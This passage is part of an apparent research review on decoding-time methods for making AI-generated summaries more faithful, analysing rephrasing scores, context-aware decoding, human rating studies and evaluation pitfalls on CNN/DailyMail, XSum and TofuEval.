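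$$\text{MINT} = 1 - \frac{5}{\frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} + \frac{1}{p_3} + \frac{1}{p_4} + \frac{1}{r}}$$

A fully copied summary scores 0. For the bakery article, leaving out a small correction for zero counts, the scores are:

| Summary | Faithful? | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | $r$ | MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bakery in Lyon caught fire on Tuesday night | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
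| A Lyon bakery caught fire on Tuesday night | Yes | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| A bakery in Paris caught fire on Tuesday night | No | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

MINT scores a harmless rewording and a wrong city the same. Correcting "Paris" to "Lyon" would lower MINT from 0.40 to 0, so when steering lowers MINT, part of the drop comes from removing errors.

To see how rephrasing affects faithfulness, Dreyer and colleagues made BART copy more or less without retraining it. For each copied run of $n$ words, they multiplied the summary's probability by $2^{-n^2/h^2}$. With $h$ = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability and a run of eight divides it by 16. Inverting the factor rewards copying instead. Crowdworkers then judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. The percentages were:

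| Setting | MINT, CNN/DailyMail | Faithful, CNN/DailyMail | MINT, XSum | Faithful, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying, $h$ = 2 | 9.7 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary decoding | 17.6 | 91.2 | 80.8 | 45.3 |
| Penalty for copying, $h$ = 4 | 43.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 43.7 |
| Penalty for copying, $h$ = 2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 40.7 |

The more the summaries rephrased the source, the less faithful they were. In one example, an article described a panda cub's five-minute debut on a zoo's live stream. Two summaries with MINT scores (a measure of rephrasing) of 46% and 67% got this right, but a third, at 80%, described a live-streamed birth that lasted five minutes.

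Copying explains only part of the difference between the datasets. At a MINT of 50%, the trend lines put the CNN/DailyMail model at 84.4% faithful and the XSum model at 56.7%.

CAD should encourage copying, because it boosts the source's wording along with its facts. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, found this effect in dialogues where the model answers from a supplied text. Their score rises when a reply uses words from the text and falls when it copies them in long runs. CAD scored lower than greedy decoding on all six models, with 23.8 against 34.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 36.5 against 39.3 for Qwen2.5-14B. Copying is a more obvious fault in a conversation than in a summary, so the effect may not be as large for readers of news summaries.

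### Comparing systems that copy equally

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked in *Faithful or Extractive?* whether methods for improving faithfulness do better than a plain summariser that copies just as much. They split the training examples into four groups by the share of each reference summary's words that came from the article, and trained a copy of BART on each group. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, the four models took 50%, 61%, 74% and 87% of their words from the source. Annotators judged 71.8%, 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2% of their output faithful.

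These four points form a control curve. A system above the curve has what Ladhak and colleagues call better effective faithfulness. In the table, the control column comes from straight lines between the points:

| System | Words from the source (%) | Faithful (%) | Control (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all training data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Training only on tokens that DAE accepts | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
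| Dropping the examples that fit worst | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

The selector takes the outputs of the four control models and picks the most rephrased one that a retrained FactCC classifies as faithful. It was the only one of these systems to beat the curve on Gigaword. Choosing by the annotators' own verdicts, as a perfect selector would, did far better, giving 98.0% faithful headlines with 63.6% of the words copied.

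Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the two earlier methods, which both change the training, gained mostly by copying more, but their figures support a weaker claim. The curve is nearly flat in this range, so moving from 76.1% to 79.6% copied words should add only about 0.6 points, whereas dropping the worst-fitting examples added 3.8. The comparison shows that training on references that copy more would have worked about as well as either method. With 200 headlines per system, differences of a point or so could be chance.

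### How much rephrasing does lookahead cost?

Wan and colleagues compared human judgements of faithfulness with MINT scores on 200 XSum articles. Compared with beam search, lookahead raised faithfulness by 29.89% and lowered MINT by 7.27%, both in relative terms. The ratio between these changes, which they report as about four to one, means little because the two measures are on different scales.

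A better test is how much copying alone would raise faithfulness for the same loss of rephrasing. Dreyer and colleagues, who also used BART on XSum, rewarded the model for copying. Their reward lowered MINT by 7.8% and raised faithfulness by 14%, about half of lookahead's gain. A much stronger reward lowered MINT by 31% but raised faithfulness by only 19%. Lookahead therefore seems to do more than make the model copy. The comparison is approximate, because the articles differed and Dreyer and colleagues restored the missing opening sentence before people judged the XSum summaries.

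Wan and colleagues also tried a version of lookahead that rewards rephrasing. It scores each completed summary $\hat{y}$ by

$$h(\hat{y}, D) = 0.75 \cdot \text{BS-Fact}(\hat{y}, D) + 0.25 \cdot \text{MINT}(\hat{y}, D)$$

On XSum, this version rephrased more than ordinary lookahead, at a small cost in faithfulness.

The formula risks selecting unfaithful summaries because MINT also rewards invented words. Suppose one completed summary copies the sentence about Lyon and has a BS-Fact score of 0.95, while another changes "Lyon" to "Paris" and has a score of 0.9375. Ordinary lookahead selects "Lyon". With the combined score, "Paris" scores higher, 0.80 to 0.71, because the error raises MINT by 0.40. XSum summaries already share few long phrases with their articles, so a single word probably changes MINT much less there, which may explain the small loss.

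### What gets left out

Steering can remove true background facts along with false ones. The year "2016" in the summary of the London mayoral race helps a reader, but a method that penalises anything that isn't in the article would tend to delete it.

Copying can also crowd out main points. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) found that passages extracted from a long document tend to describe one event at length, while rephrased text covers the same event in fewer words and leaves room for others. In a 50-word summary, a copied 30-word sentence leaves only 20 words for everything else.

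Omissions are harder to detect than inventions because there is no wrong phrase to find. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests for them by replacing one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, such as a different month for the bakery's reopening, and measuring how much less likely the summary becomes. A summary that states the original month should become much less likely, while the likelihood of one that leaves it out should hardly change. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with the fact included in only one summary in each pair, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 for four models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

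Few studies, even recent ones, measure what steered summaries leave out. Harary and colleagues report faithfulness, ROUGE-L, fluency and speed for their PrefixNLI penalty, and Zhang and colleagues report ROUGE-L, FactKB and BERT-P in their main summarization results for CFB. None of these scores measures how many of the source's main points a summary includes.

ROUGE-L gives some indirect evidence on whether steered summaries lose main points in CNN/DailyMail, where the reference summaries are mostly faithful. Harary and colleagues' penalty raised the score from 18.9 to 19.8 for the 1B model and changed it by only 0.1 for the 3B and 8B models. Losing many main points would probably have lowered these scores. However, ROUGE-L combines precision and recall, so a shorter summary can offset the loss of a main point by having fewer surplus words. Wan and colleagues asked people which summaries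 were most informative, and lookahead ranked first.

A faithfulness score does not measure completeness, and a more complete summary can be less faithful. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that models that reason before answering included more of the key content but were no more faithful, and sometimes less so. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 75.8% for completeness against 71.7% for DeepSeek-V3, but V3 was more faithful. These models were not steered.

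A steered summary can score higher for faithfulness simply because it is shorter. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that, for nearly all the models it tested, the last part of a summary was the least faithful, and that the decline was worse in longer summaries. If three sentences have support scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80, their average is 0.90, and deleting the last sentence raises it to 0.95 without changing the other two. Contrasting methods can change a summary's length because they also alter the probability of stopping. Shi, Wang and Harary's teams don't include average lengths in their main results, so it is unclear how much of their gains comes from shorter summaries.

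### Main and marginal topics

Steering changed faithfulness most when the prompt asked about something the source barely covers. TofuEval has three topics for each of 100 interviews and meetings, and Wang and colleagues report separate AlignScores for main and marginal topics. Each cell gives the score for main topics and then for marginal ones:

| Model | Greedy | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
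| Llama2-13B | 72.5 / 46.2 | 84.0 / 69.1 | 83.9 / 69.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 73.5 / 51.6 | 86.8 / 72.9 | 83.2 / 72.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 81.6 / 61.2 | 87.3 / 73.6 | 88.1 / 75.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.6 / 45.8 | 67.6 / 67.5 | 77.6 / 62.8 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 80.2 / 73.5 | 79.6 / 80.8 | 82.8 / 76.0 |

For the four base models, greedy decoding scored 20 to 26 points lower on marginal topics than on main ones. The transcripts had only a line or two on a marginal topic, so the models probably filled out the summary from their training. AdaCAD gained 15 to 23 points on marginal topics, about twice as much as on main ones.

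The instruction-tuned model started with a much smaller gap between its main-topic and marginal-topic scores, and AdaCAD raised both by about 2.5 points. CAD raised the marginal-topic score by 7.3 points and slightly lowered the main-topic score. CAD also beat AdaCAD on marginal topics for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, so adaptive strength was not consistently better on those topics. Each marginal-topic score is based on only about 75 summaries, which makes the smaller differences unreliable.

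AlignScore checks whether the transcript supports a summary, but not whether the summary is about the requested topic. In the Long Beach example, a copied sentence about air pollution would score well as a summary of "Fiscal Year 2016". Wang and colleagues could not use ROUGE either, because TofuEval doesn't support comparison with reference summaries. The largest gains from steering are on TofuEval, where the scores can't show whether the summaries answered the request.

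## Do human readers judge steered summaries more faithful?

The clearest human evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who asked crowd workers to compare ordinary decoding with re-ranking and lookahead. On XSum, the workers judged summaries faithful more often with lookahead than with beam search. Re-ranking had a smaller lead that could be due to chance. On CNN/DailyMail, they judged almost every beam-search summary faithful, with or without steering.

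### Ratings of re-ranking and lookahead

Wan and colleagues took 200 articles from each dataset and had BART summarise them with five decoding methods. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated one sentence of each summary. One star meant a major error, two stars a minor error and three stars no error. Three workers rated each summary and the majority decided. To qualify, workers had to describe the errors in three faulty summaries in their own words. They spent a median of 57.5 seconds on each rating. The percentages were:

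| Method | Major error, XSum | Minor error, XSum | No error, XSum | No error, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 55.0 | 13.0 | 32.0 | 81.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 43.0 | 12.0 | 45.0 | 92.5 |
| Beam search | 44.5 | 12.0 | 43.5 | 98.0 |
| Re-ranking | 36.5 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 98.5 |
| Lookahead | 31.5 | 12.0 | 56.5 | 98.5 |

With 200 articles, some of these differences could easily come from the choice of articles. The standard error estimates how much a difference would typically vary from one random sample to another. For two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ independent summaries, it is

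$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For beam search and lookahead on XSum, this gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2458/200 + 0.2458/200}$, or about 5.0 percentage points. Chance alone seldom produces a difference of more than two standard errors. Lookahead's lead of 13.0 points over beam search is 2.6 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 23 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Re-ranking's lead of 6.0 points over beam search is only 1.2 standard errors, with an interval from −4 to 16, so it could be due to chance. So could lookahead's lead of 7.0 points over re-ranking (the paper's text gives 5).

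This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because every method summarised the same articles. An article that is easy for beam search is likely to be easy for re-ranking too, and re-ranking sometimes picks the same summary as beam search. The standard error of the difference therefore depends mainly on how many articles got different verdicts under the two methods. Suppose there were 40, with re-ranking better on 26 and worse on 14. The standard error would then be 3.1 points, and re-ranking's lead would still fall just short of two standard errors. With 30 such articles and the same lead, it would exceed two standard errors. Publishing the paired verdicts would let readers check whether it does.

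Lookahead's whole gain on XSum came from a 13-point drop in major errors, while minor errors stayed at 12%. Copying probably explains only about half of the gain. The workers still found an error in 43.5% of lookahead's summaries.

On CNN/DailyMail, the difference between beam search and either steering method is one summary out of 200. There was almost no room for improvement, partly because the workers rated only one sentence per summary. If 2% of sentences contain an error and the errors are independent, 6% to 8% of summaries with three or four sentences contain at least one error. A study of whole summaries might therefore have found a difference that this study could not.

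The ratings also show how much the choice of baseline matters. With no steering, beam search scored 16.5 points higher than nucleus sampling on CNN/DailyMail, a larger difference than lookahead's gain over beam search on XSum.

The instructions mix two standards, truth and faithfulness to the article. They describe a major error as one that knowledgeable readers would recognise and a newspaper would have to correct, which tests whether the sentence is true. But one of their examples is a summary that gives a time for a fire that the article doesn't mention, which tests faithfulness. A worker could reasonably give three stars to a summary with a true addition, such as "2016" in the summary of the London mayoral race. The ratings may therefore give steering too little credit for removing such additions.

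### Which summaries are most informative?

For informativeness, Wan and colleagues used best-worst scaling. Three workers per article saw the five methods' summaries in random order and picked the one that best expressed the article's main points and the one that did so worst. A method's score is the percentage of times workers chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst, so it runs from −100 to 100:

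| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | −20.5 | −23.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 3.0 | −8.2 |
| Beam search | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Re-ranking | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| Lookahead | 17.7 | 31.0 |

Lookahead came first on both datasets, although its ROUGE-L was 1.3 points below beam search's on CNN/DailyMail and 1.8 below on XSum. It led beam search by 22.5 points on CNN/DailyMail and 15.9 on XSum. Both leads are more than twice the standard error of a difference between two methods, which is about 7 points even if the three workers' choices for an article count as only one. This is good evidence that lookahead did not become more faithful by leaving out the main points, and that a small drop in ROUGE-L need not mean a worse summary.

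Re-ranking scored 11.3 points below beam search on CNN/DailyMail and gained almost nothing in faithfulness, so the readers' judgments don't support using it on that dataset.

### Ratings of Context-Fidelity Boosting

Zhang and colleagues had three experts rate the token-aware version of CFB against CAD and AdaCAD. The experts saw outputs for 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 questions from NQ-Swap, and scored each output from 1 to 5:

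| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 3.82 | 4.15 | 3.76 |
| AdaCAD | 4.03 | 4.21 | 3.89 |
| CFB, token-aware | 4.31 | 4.18 | 4.12 |

GPT-4o also judged the outputs and ranked the methods in the same order. It counted an average of 1.24 hallucinations per output for CAD, 0.95 for AdaCAD and 0.67 for CFB. The paper gives no margin of error. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of a difference is 0.1, and CFB's faithfulness leads of 0.49 and 0.28 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

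A more serious problem is that each score averages over summaries and short answers. On NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts the model's memory, token-aware CFB gave the passage's answer only 11% to 36% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 74% to 87% for AdaCAD. These figures are hard to reconcile with CFB's average of 4.31. Even if all 100 of its summaries had received a 5, its answers would need to average 3.62. If 36% of the answers were correct and rated 5, the rest would still need to average about 2.9, despite not matching the passage. The accuracy measure may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently, or the experts may have been lenient. Separate scores for the two tasks would show how much of CFB's lead comes from summaries.

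The experts also rated no unsteered outputs, so the study can't show whether people find any of the three methods better than ordinary decoding. This matters for CAD because Shi and colleagues relied on automatic scores, as van der Poel and colleagues did for CPMI. The contrasting methods therefore have much weaker support from human readers than lookahead does. PINOCCHIO also beat beam search in human ratings, though partly by skipping difficult articles.

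### How much do raters agree?

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that raters actually show, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if the same labels were handed out at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected labels for passages of chatbot answers to medical questions, and pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time. But only about 10% of the labels marked an error, so two labels drawn at random would differ just 18.2% of the time. The annotators differed 15.5% of the time, so alpha was 1 − 15.5/18.2, or 0.15.

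Wan and colleagues' faithfulness ratings had an alpha of 0.57 on XSum and 0.63 on CNN/DailyMail, which is moderate agreement, well above chance. For informativeness, alpha was only 0.32 and 0.22, which is less surprising, since readers can differ about what matters in an article. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much their experts agreed. Agreement on ratings of this kind can be far from complete. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries of documents with tables, all three annotators gave identical ratings to between 69.4% and 74.8% of claims, depending on the quality they were rating.

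Random mistakes by raters tend to shrink the measured difference between two methods. If the majority verdict is wrong 10% of the time for faithful and unfaithful summaries alike, a true gap of 16 points shrinks to about 13. More raters would make the majority verdict more reliable. If each rater is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of nine 98%. Studies usually collect three judgements per summary, although *SummaC* (2021) cites Falke and colleagues' finding that high agreement may require as many as eight.

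Even careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a summary is faithful. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and other models. About 9% of the sentences were supported only if the reader added outside knowledge. For example, one article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will accept the sentence, but another may call it unsupported. Ding and colleagues gave such cases their own label. Without that label, a method could get better ratings just by staying closer to the source's wording, for example by writing "green jacket" instead of "Masters".

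In other studies, raters mark the exact words that are unsupported (span-level annotation). For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), annotators selected each doubtful phrase in a summary, labelled it, explained the label and, where possible, linked the phrase to the relevant part of the source. The labels were unwanted, benign (unsupported but acceptable to a reader) and questionable, and each summary took the worst label given to any of its phrases. After the annotators had discussed their disagreements, alpha was 0.75 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted cases alone, and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category. In the first round, alpha was as low as 0 for some of the work, though Bao and colleagues had deliberately chosen summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed.

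Raters also differ over where an error begins and ends. Suppose one marks "injured the owner" in a summary of the bakery fire, and another marks "injured the owner, Claire Morel". They share three of the five marked words, an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.6. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a research team marked hallucinations in model answers by hand. Their marks had an average overlap of 0.43 with the official labels, though the team did not have the exact texts on which those labels were based.

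### Errors that readers miss

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) collected verdicts on the faithfulness of 96 summaries of short stories. Mechanical Turk workers called 97% of the summaries faithful, Upwork freelancers 64%, and the paper's own authors 45%. Wan and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk workers, so their figure of 98% on CNN/DailyMail deserves some caution, although those workers had passed a test and found errors in more than half of the beam-search summaries of XSum articles.

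Subbiah and colleagues then had three Upwork freelancers label every sentence. Their agreement was excellent, with a Fleiss kappa (another measure corrected for chance) of 0.85. Yet after the team added errors found in other ways, the number of unfaithful summaries rose from 35 to 60. The freelancers had missed many of the same errors. In one summary, for example, a man both rejects and insults a woman, but in the story his husband insults her. The three authors who served as experts also missed errors. They at first agreed unanimously on only 46% of the summaries, and even after discussing the rest they overlooked 11 unfaithful ones that the freelancers had caught. Stories need more interpretation than news, so the share of missed errors is probably lower for CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

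People are more likely to miss errors when they give a whole summary a single verdict. *Averaging Bias* compared existing human labels with language models' verdicts on each sentence. If people fail a summary whenever one sentence is unsupported, their label should match the verdict on its worst sentence. On two of the four collections, the labels were closer to the average verdict across sentences for all five models, as if people had accepted summaries that were mostly right. In some HaluEval summaries that people had passed, all five models flagged the same sentences, and a manual review confirmed 24 of 27 flagged sentences as errors. Steering that removes one error from a long summary may therefore leave its human label unchanged. Wan and colleagues' workers rated one sentence at a time, which largely avoids this problem.

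The results also depend on how ratings are combined. Atasoy and colleagues describe two common rules. SummEval summaries are labelled faithful only if all three experts gave them the top score, whereas QAGS-C labels follow the majority on each sentence. If one rater spots a wrong date and the other two see no error, the summary fails under the first rule and passes under the second. Wan and colleagues used a majority vote, so their figures leave out any error that only one worker noticed.

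Showing raters a language model's suggestions helps them find more errors, but it can also mislead them. In *STORYSUMM*, freelancers who read GPT-4's list of possible errors caught more unfaithful summaries than the authors did, but they also accepted some false alarms. In one story, the narrator suffers under a curse that a woman aimed at the narrator's father, and the summary called the narrator a victim of the curse. GPT-4 listed this as a mistake and the freelancers agreed, although the narrator says the woman "cursed me to this life".

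## How much of the gain survives other baselines, models and scores?

For most models, CAD's gains on news summaries shrink to a few points or vanish when researchers compare it with greedy decoding instead of nucleus sampling. Methods that use a checker to guide decoding do better against strong baselines, but some of their scores are inflated because a related checker does the scoring. Switching from a very small model to a larger one can improve faithfulness more than steering the small model does, and in less time.

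### Ordinary decoding methods compared

The choice among ordinary decoding methods can matter more than steering. Wan and colleagues ran the summarisers BART and PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail with several settings of nucleus sampling and beam search. A higher FactCC score is better, and so is a lower DAE error rate:

| Decoding | FactCC, BART | DAE errors, BART | FactCC, PEGASUS | DAE errors, PEGASUS |
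|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 54.1 | 21.6 | 38.8 | 28.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.5 | 66.7 | 10.1 | 51.5 | 17.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 69.6 | 8.2 | 53.0 | 15.4 |
| Beam search, 2 candidates | 76.0 | 5.8 | 57.8 | 11.4 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 84.2 | 3.3 | 65.3 | 8.2 |

For BART, switching from nucleus sampling at 0.9 to beam search with ten beams lowered the DAE error rate by 18.3 points. Adding lookahead to that beam search lowered it by another 1.6 points. A steering method could therefore have a much lower error rate than nucleus sampling and still do worse than plain beam search.

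On XSum, greedy decoding and beam search scored within two points of each other on DAE for both models, and nucleus sampling at 0.9 scored 8 to 13 points worse than either. Greedy decoding is therefore a reasonable baseline for XSum but a fairly weak one for CNN/DailyMail.

Some of the BART results on XSum look wrong. With a threshold of 0.1, nucleus sampling should almost always pick the most likely token, because that token's probability usually reaches the threshold alone. The scores at 0.1 match those of greedy decoding on CNN/DailyMail, and so do PEGASUS's scores on XSum. But BART's DAE error rate on XSum was 76.1 at 0.1 and nearly the same at every other threshold, compared with 65.4 for greedy decoding. The program may have used a single threshold for all five runs. The figure for 0.9 is probably correct, since PEGASUS had the same error rate at that threshold.

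### CAD against greedy decoding

Shi and colleagues compared CAD with nucleus sampling at 0.9, and CAD raised ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail by 3.4 to 6.2 points for the six models without instruction training. Less random decoding might have produced much of that gain. Wang and colleagues tried both nucleus sampling and greedy decoding on CNN/DailyMail with Llama3-70B, without any steering, and chose greedy decoding for their own experiments. Nucleus sampling scored 17.5 on ROUGE-L and greedy decoding 23.5, a difference of 6.0 points. However, the greedy scores in this comparison are identical to COIECD's in the paper's main results, so they may come from the wrong row. Greedy decoding scores 24.9 in those main results, so the real difference may be larger.

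Wang and colleagues then applied greedy decoding to the steered probabilities too. The AlignScores without CAD and with it, at a contrast strength of 0.5, were:

| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 87.28 → 88.99 | 85.23 → 82.41 | 66.11 → 80.39 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.33 → 91.44 | 83.65 → 86.88 | 68.17 → 83.40 |
| Llama3-70B | 91.44 → 91.01 | 85.28 → 84.34 | 76.66 → 83.93 |
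| Mistral-7B | 80.80 → 90.61 | 58.76 → 84.94 | 63.07 → 67.64 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 88.22 → 88.52 | 82.40 → 86.54 | 78.56 → 79.86 |

With Llama3-70B, CAD slightly lowered the scores on both news datasets. These drops could easily be due to chance. If individual summary scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples of 500 is about 1.3. But these results show no sign of the large gains that CAD had over nucleus sampling.

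Most of CAD's average gain on news comes from one model, Mistral-7B. The average gain is 2.5 points on CNN/DailyMail and 6.0 on XSum, but only 0.7 and 0.9 when Mistral is excluded. Mistral's greedy summaries of XSum articles scored 58.8, while every other model scored above 82, and CAD raised them to the usual level. CAD may help more when a model does badly with a particular prompt than when it already works.

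On TofuEval, CAD helped all five models, by an average of 8.5 points. The instruction-tuned model gained only 1.3, however.

Two other sets of results differ on whether CAD helps. In the tests of CoBa, the backtracking method, CAD scored below greedy decoding in five of six comparisons. Harary and colleagues found that CAD raised the MiniCheck score of an instruction-tuned LLaMA model with one billion parameters by 3.4 points on XSum and 3.8 on CNN/DailyMail. The unsteered model used beam search, so a weak baseline can't explain this gain. The gain may depend on the model's small size.

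### Xu's repeat test

Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the CAD experiments with eight models of 3 to 11 billion parameters. Besides CNN/DailyMail and XSum, the test included two datasets of query-focused summaries, which answer a question about the source. Debatepedia's questions come from debates and PubMedQA's from biomedical research. Xu drew tokens by nucleus sampling at 0.9, from no more than the 50 likeliest tokens. Averaged over the eight models, the scores at each contrast strength were:

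| Dataset | Score | α = 0 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | FactKB | 85.2 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| | ROUGE-L | 25.8 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| XSum | FactKB | 50.1 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 58.1 |
| | ROUGE-L | 19.7 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Debatepedia | FactKB | 32.7 | 35.1 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| | ROUGE-L | 13.8 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| PubMedQA | FactKB | 89.1 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
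| | ROUGE-L | 24.0 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

On news, FactKB and ROUGE-L rise together up to a strength of 0.3, and going further adds almost nothing. On the query-focused datasets, FactKB keeps rising as ROUGE-L falls. Xu suggests that the reference answers there rephrase the source heavily, so a model that stays close to the source matches them less well. The largest trade-off was on Debatepedia with the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, where a strength of 0.3 raised FactKB from 33.9 to 43.0 and cut ROUGE-L from 18.6 to 14.5. The FactKB gains may be less reliable outside news, because FactKB's developers trained it on labelled news summaries.

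Both Xu and Shi's team tested the same two Flan-T5 models, which allows a direct comparison. The FactKB scores without and with CAD were:

| Model and dataset | Shi and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B, CNN/DailyMail | 90.2 → 93.9 | 86.0 → 85.6 |
| Flan-T5 11B, CNN/DailyMail | 90.4 → 93.1 | 82.3 → 81.8 |
| Flan-T5 3B, XSum | 31.9 → 35.9 | 53.3 → 55.6 |
| Flan-T5 11B, XSum | 29.8 → 35.0 | 54.8 → 54.9 |

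CAD's average gain was 3.9 points in the original test and 0.4 in the repeat. Part of the difference may come from the contrast strength, which was 0.5 in the original and 0.3 in the repeat. But the unsteered XSum scores also differ, by 21 and 25 points. Shi's team put the article first and asked for one sentence, while Xu put the instruction first, asked for one or two sentences, and limited the summary to between 20 and 50 tokens. These differences in setup seem to have affected FactKB scores much more than CAD did.

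The small gains for Flan-T5 suggested that CAD helps instruction-tuned models less. Xu's results only partly support this. Xu tested MPT-7B and Mistral-7B with and without instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned MPT gained more FactKB points from CAD than the base model (4.8 against 4.2 on CNN/DailyMail, and 11.1 against 7.4 on XSum), but the instruction-tuned Mistral gained fewer (2.5 against 5.5 on CNN/DailyMail, and 7.7 against 8.8 on XSum).

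CAD raised FactKB for six of the eight models on CNN/DailyMail and for all eight on XSum, which is good evidence that Shi and colleagues' result was not due to chance. Like them, Xu compared CAD with random sampling, so the results don't show that CAD beats greedy decoding or beam search.

### Two papers that disagree about AdaCAD

Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both compared AdaCAD with CAD on news summaries, using Mistral-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B. Each paper reports three scores per model on each of two datasets, which gives 18 comparisons. Wang et al., who introduced AdaCAD, found that it beat CAD in 15 of them. Zhang et al., who introduced the rival method CFB, found that AdaCAD lost to CAD in 17.

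Wang's team used base models, greedy decoding and AlignScore, while Zhang's used instruction-tuned models, random sampling and FactKB. The choice between AlignScore and FactKB doesn't affect ROUGE-L, so it can't explain AdaCAD's low ROUGE-L in Zhang's test. Instruction training is also an unlikely cause, because the two methods were within 1.3 points of each other on every news score when Wang's team tested Llama3-70B-Instruct.

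Random sampling puts AdaCAD at a disadvantage, but that probably explains only some of the gap. If the source-free distribution were flat, AdaCAD at its lower bound of 0.3 would act like sampling at a temperature of 0.77, not far from CAD's 0.67. Ordinary sampling has a temperature of 1, so AdaCAD should usually score between ordinary sampling and CAD.

Xu's results make the AdaCAD figures look even stranger. On CNN/DailyMail, an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B scored 30.5 on ROUGE-L with ordinary sampling and 30.9 with CAD. AdaCAD scored 25.7 in Zhang's test, also with an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, so a fault in the prompt or the program could plausibly explain the low score. Until somebody repeats the test, CFB's lead over CAD on these datasets is better evidence for CFB than its much larger lead over AdaCAD.

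Researchers also use different prompts to get the source-free distribution. Shi's team left out the article, while Harary's team replaced it with the words "[Text omitted]". An instruction-tuned model may respond to this placeholder by asking for the missing text, an effect that would be strongest at the first token. The contrast would then partly measure the difference between summarising and asking for a document, and CAD might do better with another prompt.

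### Scoring with a related checker

Choosing summaries with a checker raises that checker's score even if the summaries don't improve. Suppose ten candidates are equally faithful, and checker A makes normally distributed random errors with standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The highest of ten such scores is on average $1.54\,\sigma_A$ above the mean, so picking the top candidate produces an apparent gain of that size.

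A second checker, B, avoids the problem only if its errors are unrelated to A's. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, B's expected score for the chosen summary rises by

$$1.54\,\rho\,\sigma_B$$

With $\rho$ = 0.5 and $\sigma_B$ = 10 points, B's scores would rise by 7.7 points without any real improvement. Two checkers can have correlated errors because they share training data or a language model, or because both tend to rate summaries that repeat the source's words as faithful.

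Wan and colleagues' re-ranking shows the risk, because they used the same four checkers to choose the summaries and to score them. The table compares the average of the four scores on XSum, with DAE's error rate subtracted from 100, with the percentage of summaries in which people found no error:

| Method | Average of four checkers | No error found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 46.5 | 43.5 |
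| Re-ranking | 54.6 | 49.5 |
| Lookahead | 50.8 | 56.5 |

Re-ranking scores higher than lookahead on the automatic checkers but lower in human ratings. The difference in human ratings could be due to chance, but the ratings do not support re-ranking's lead on the checkers. Wan and colleagues themselves say that re-ranking has the highest automatic average because it optimises those scores.

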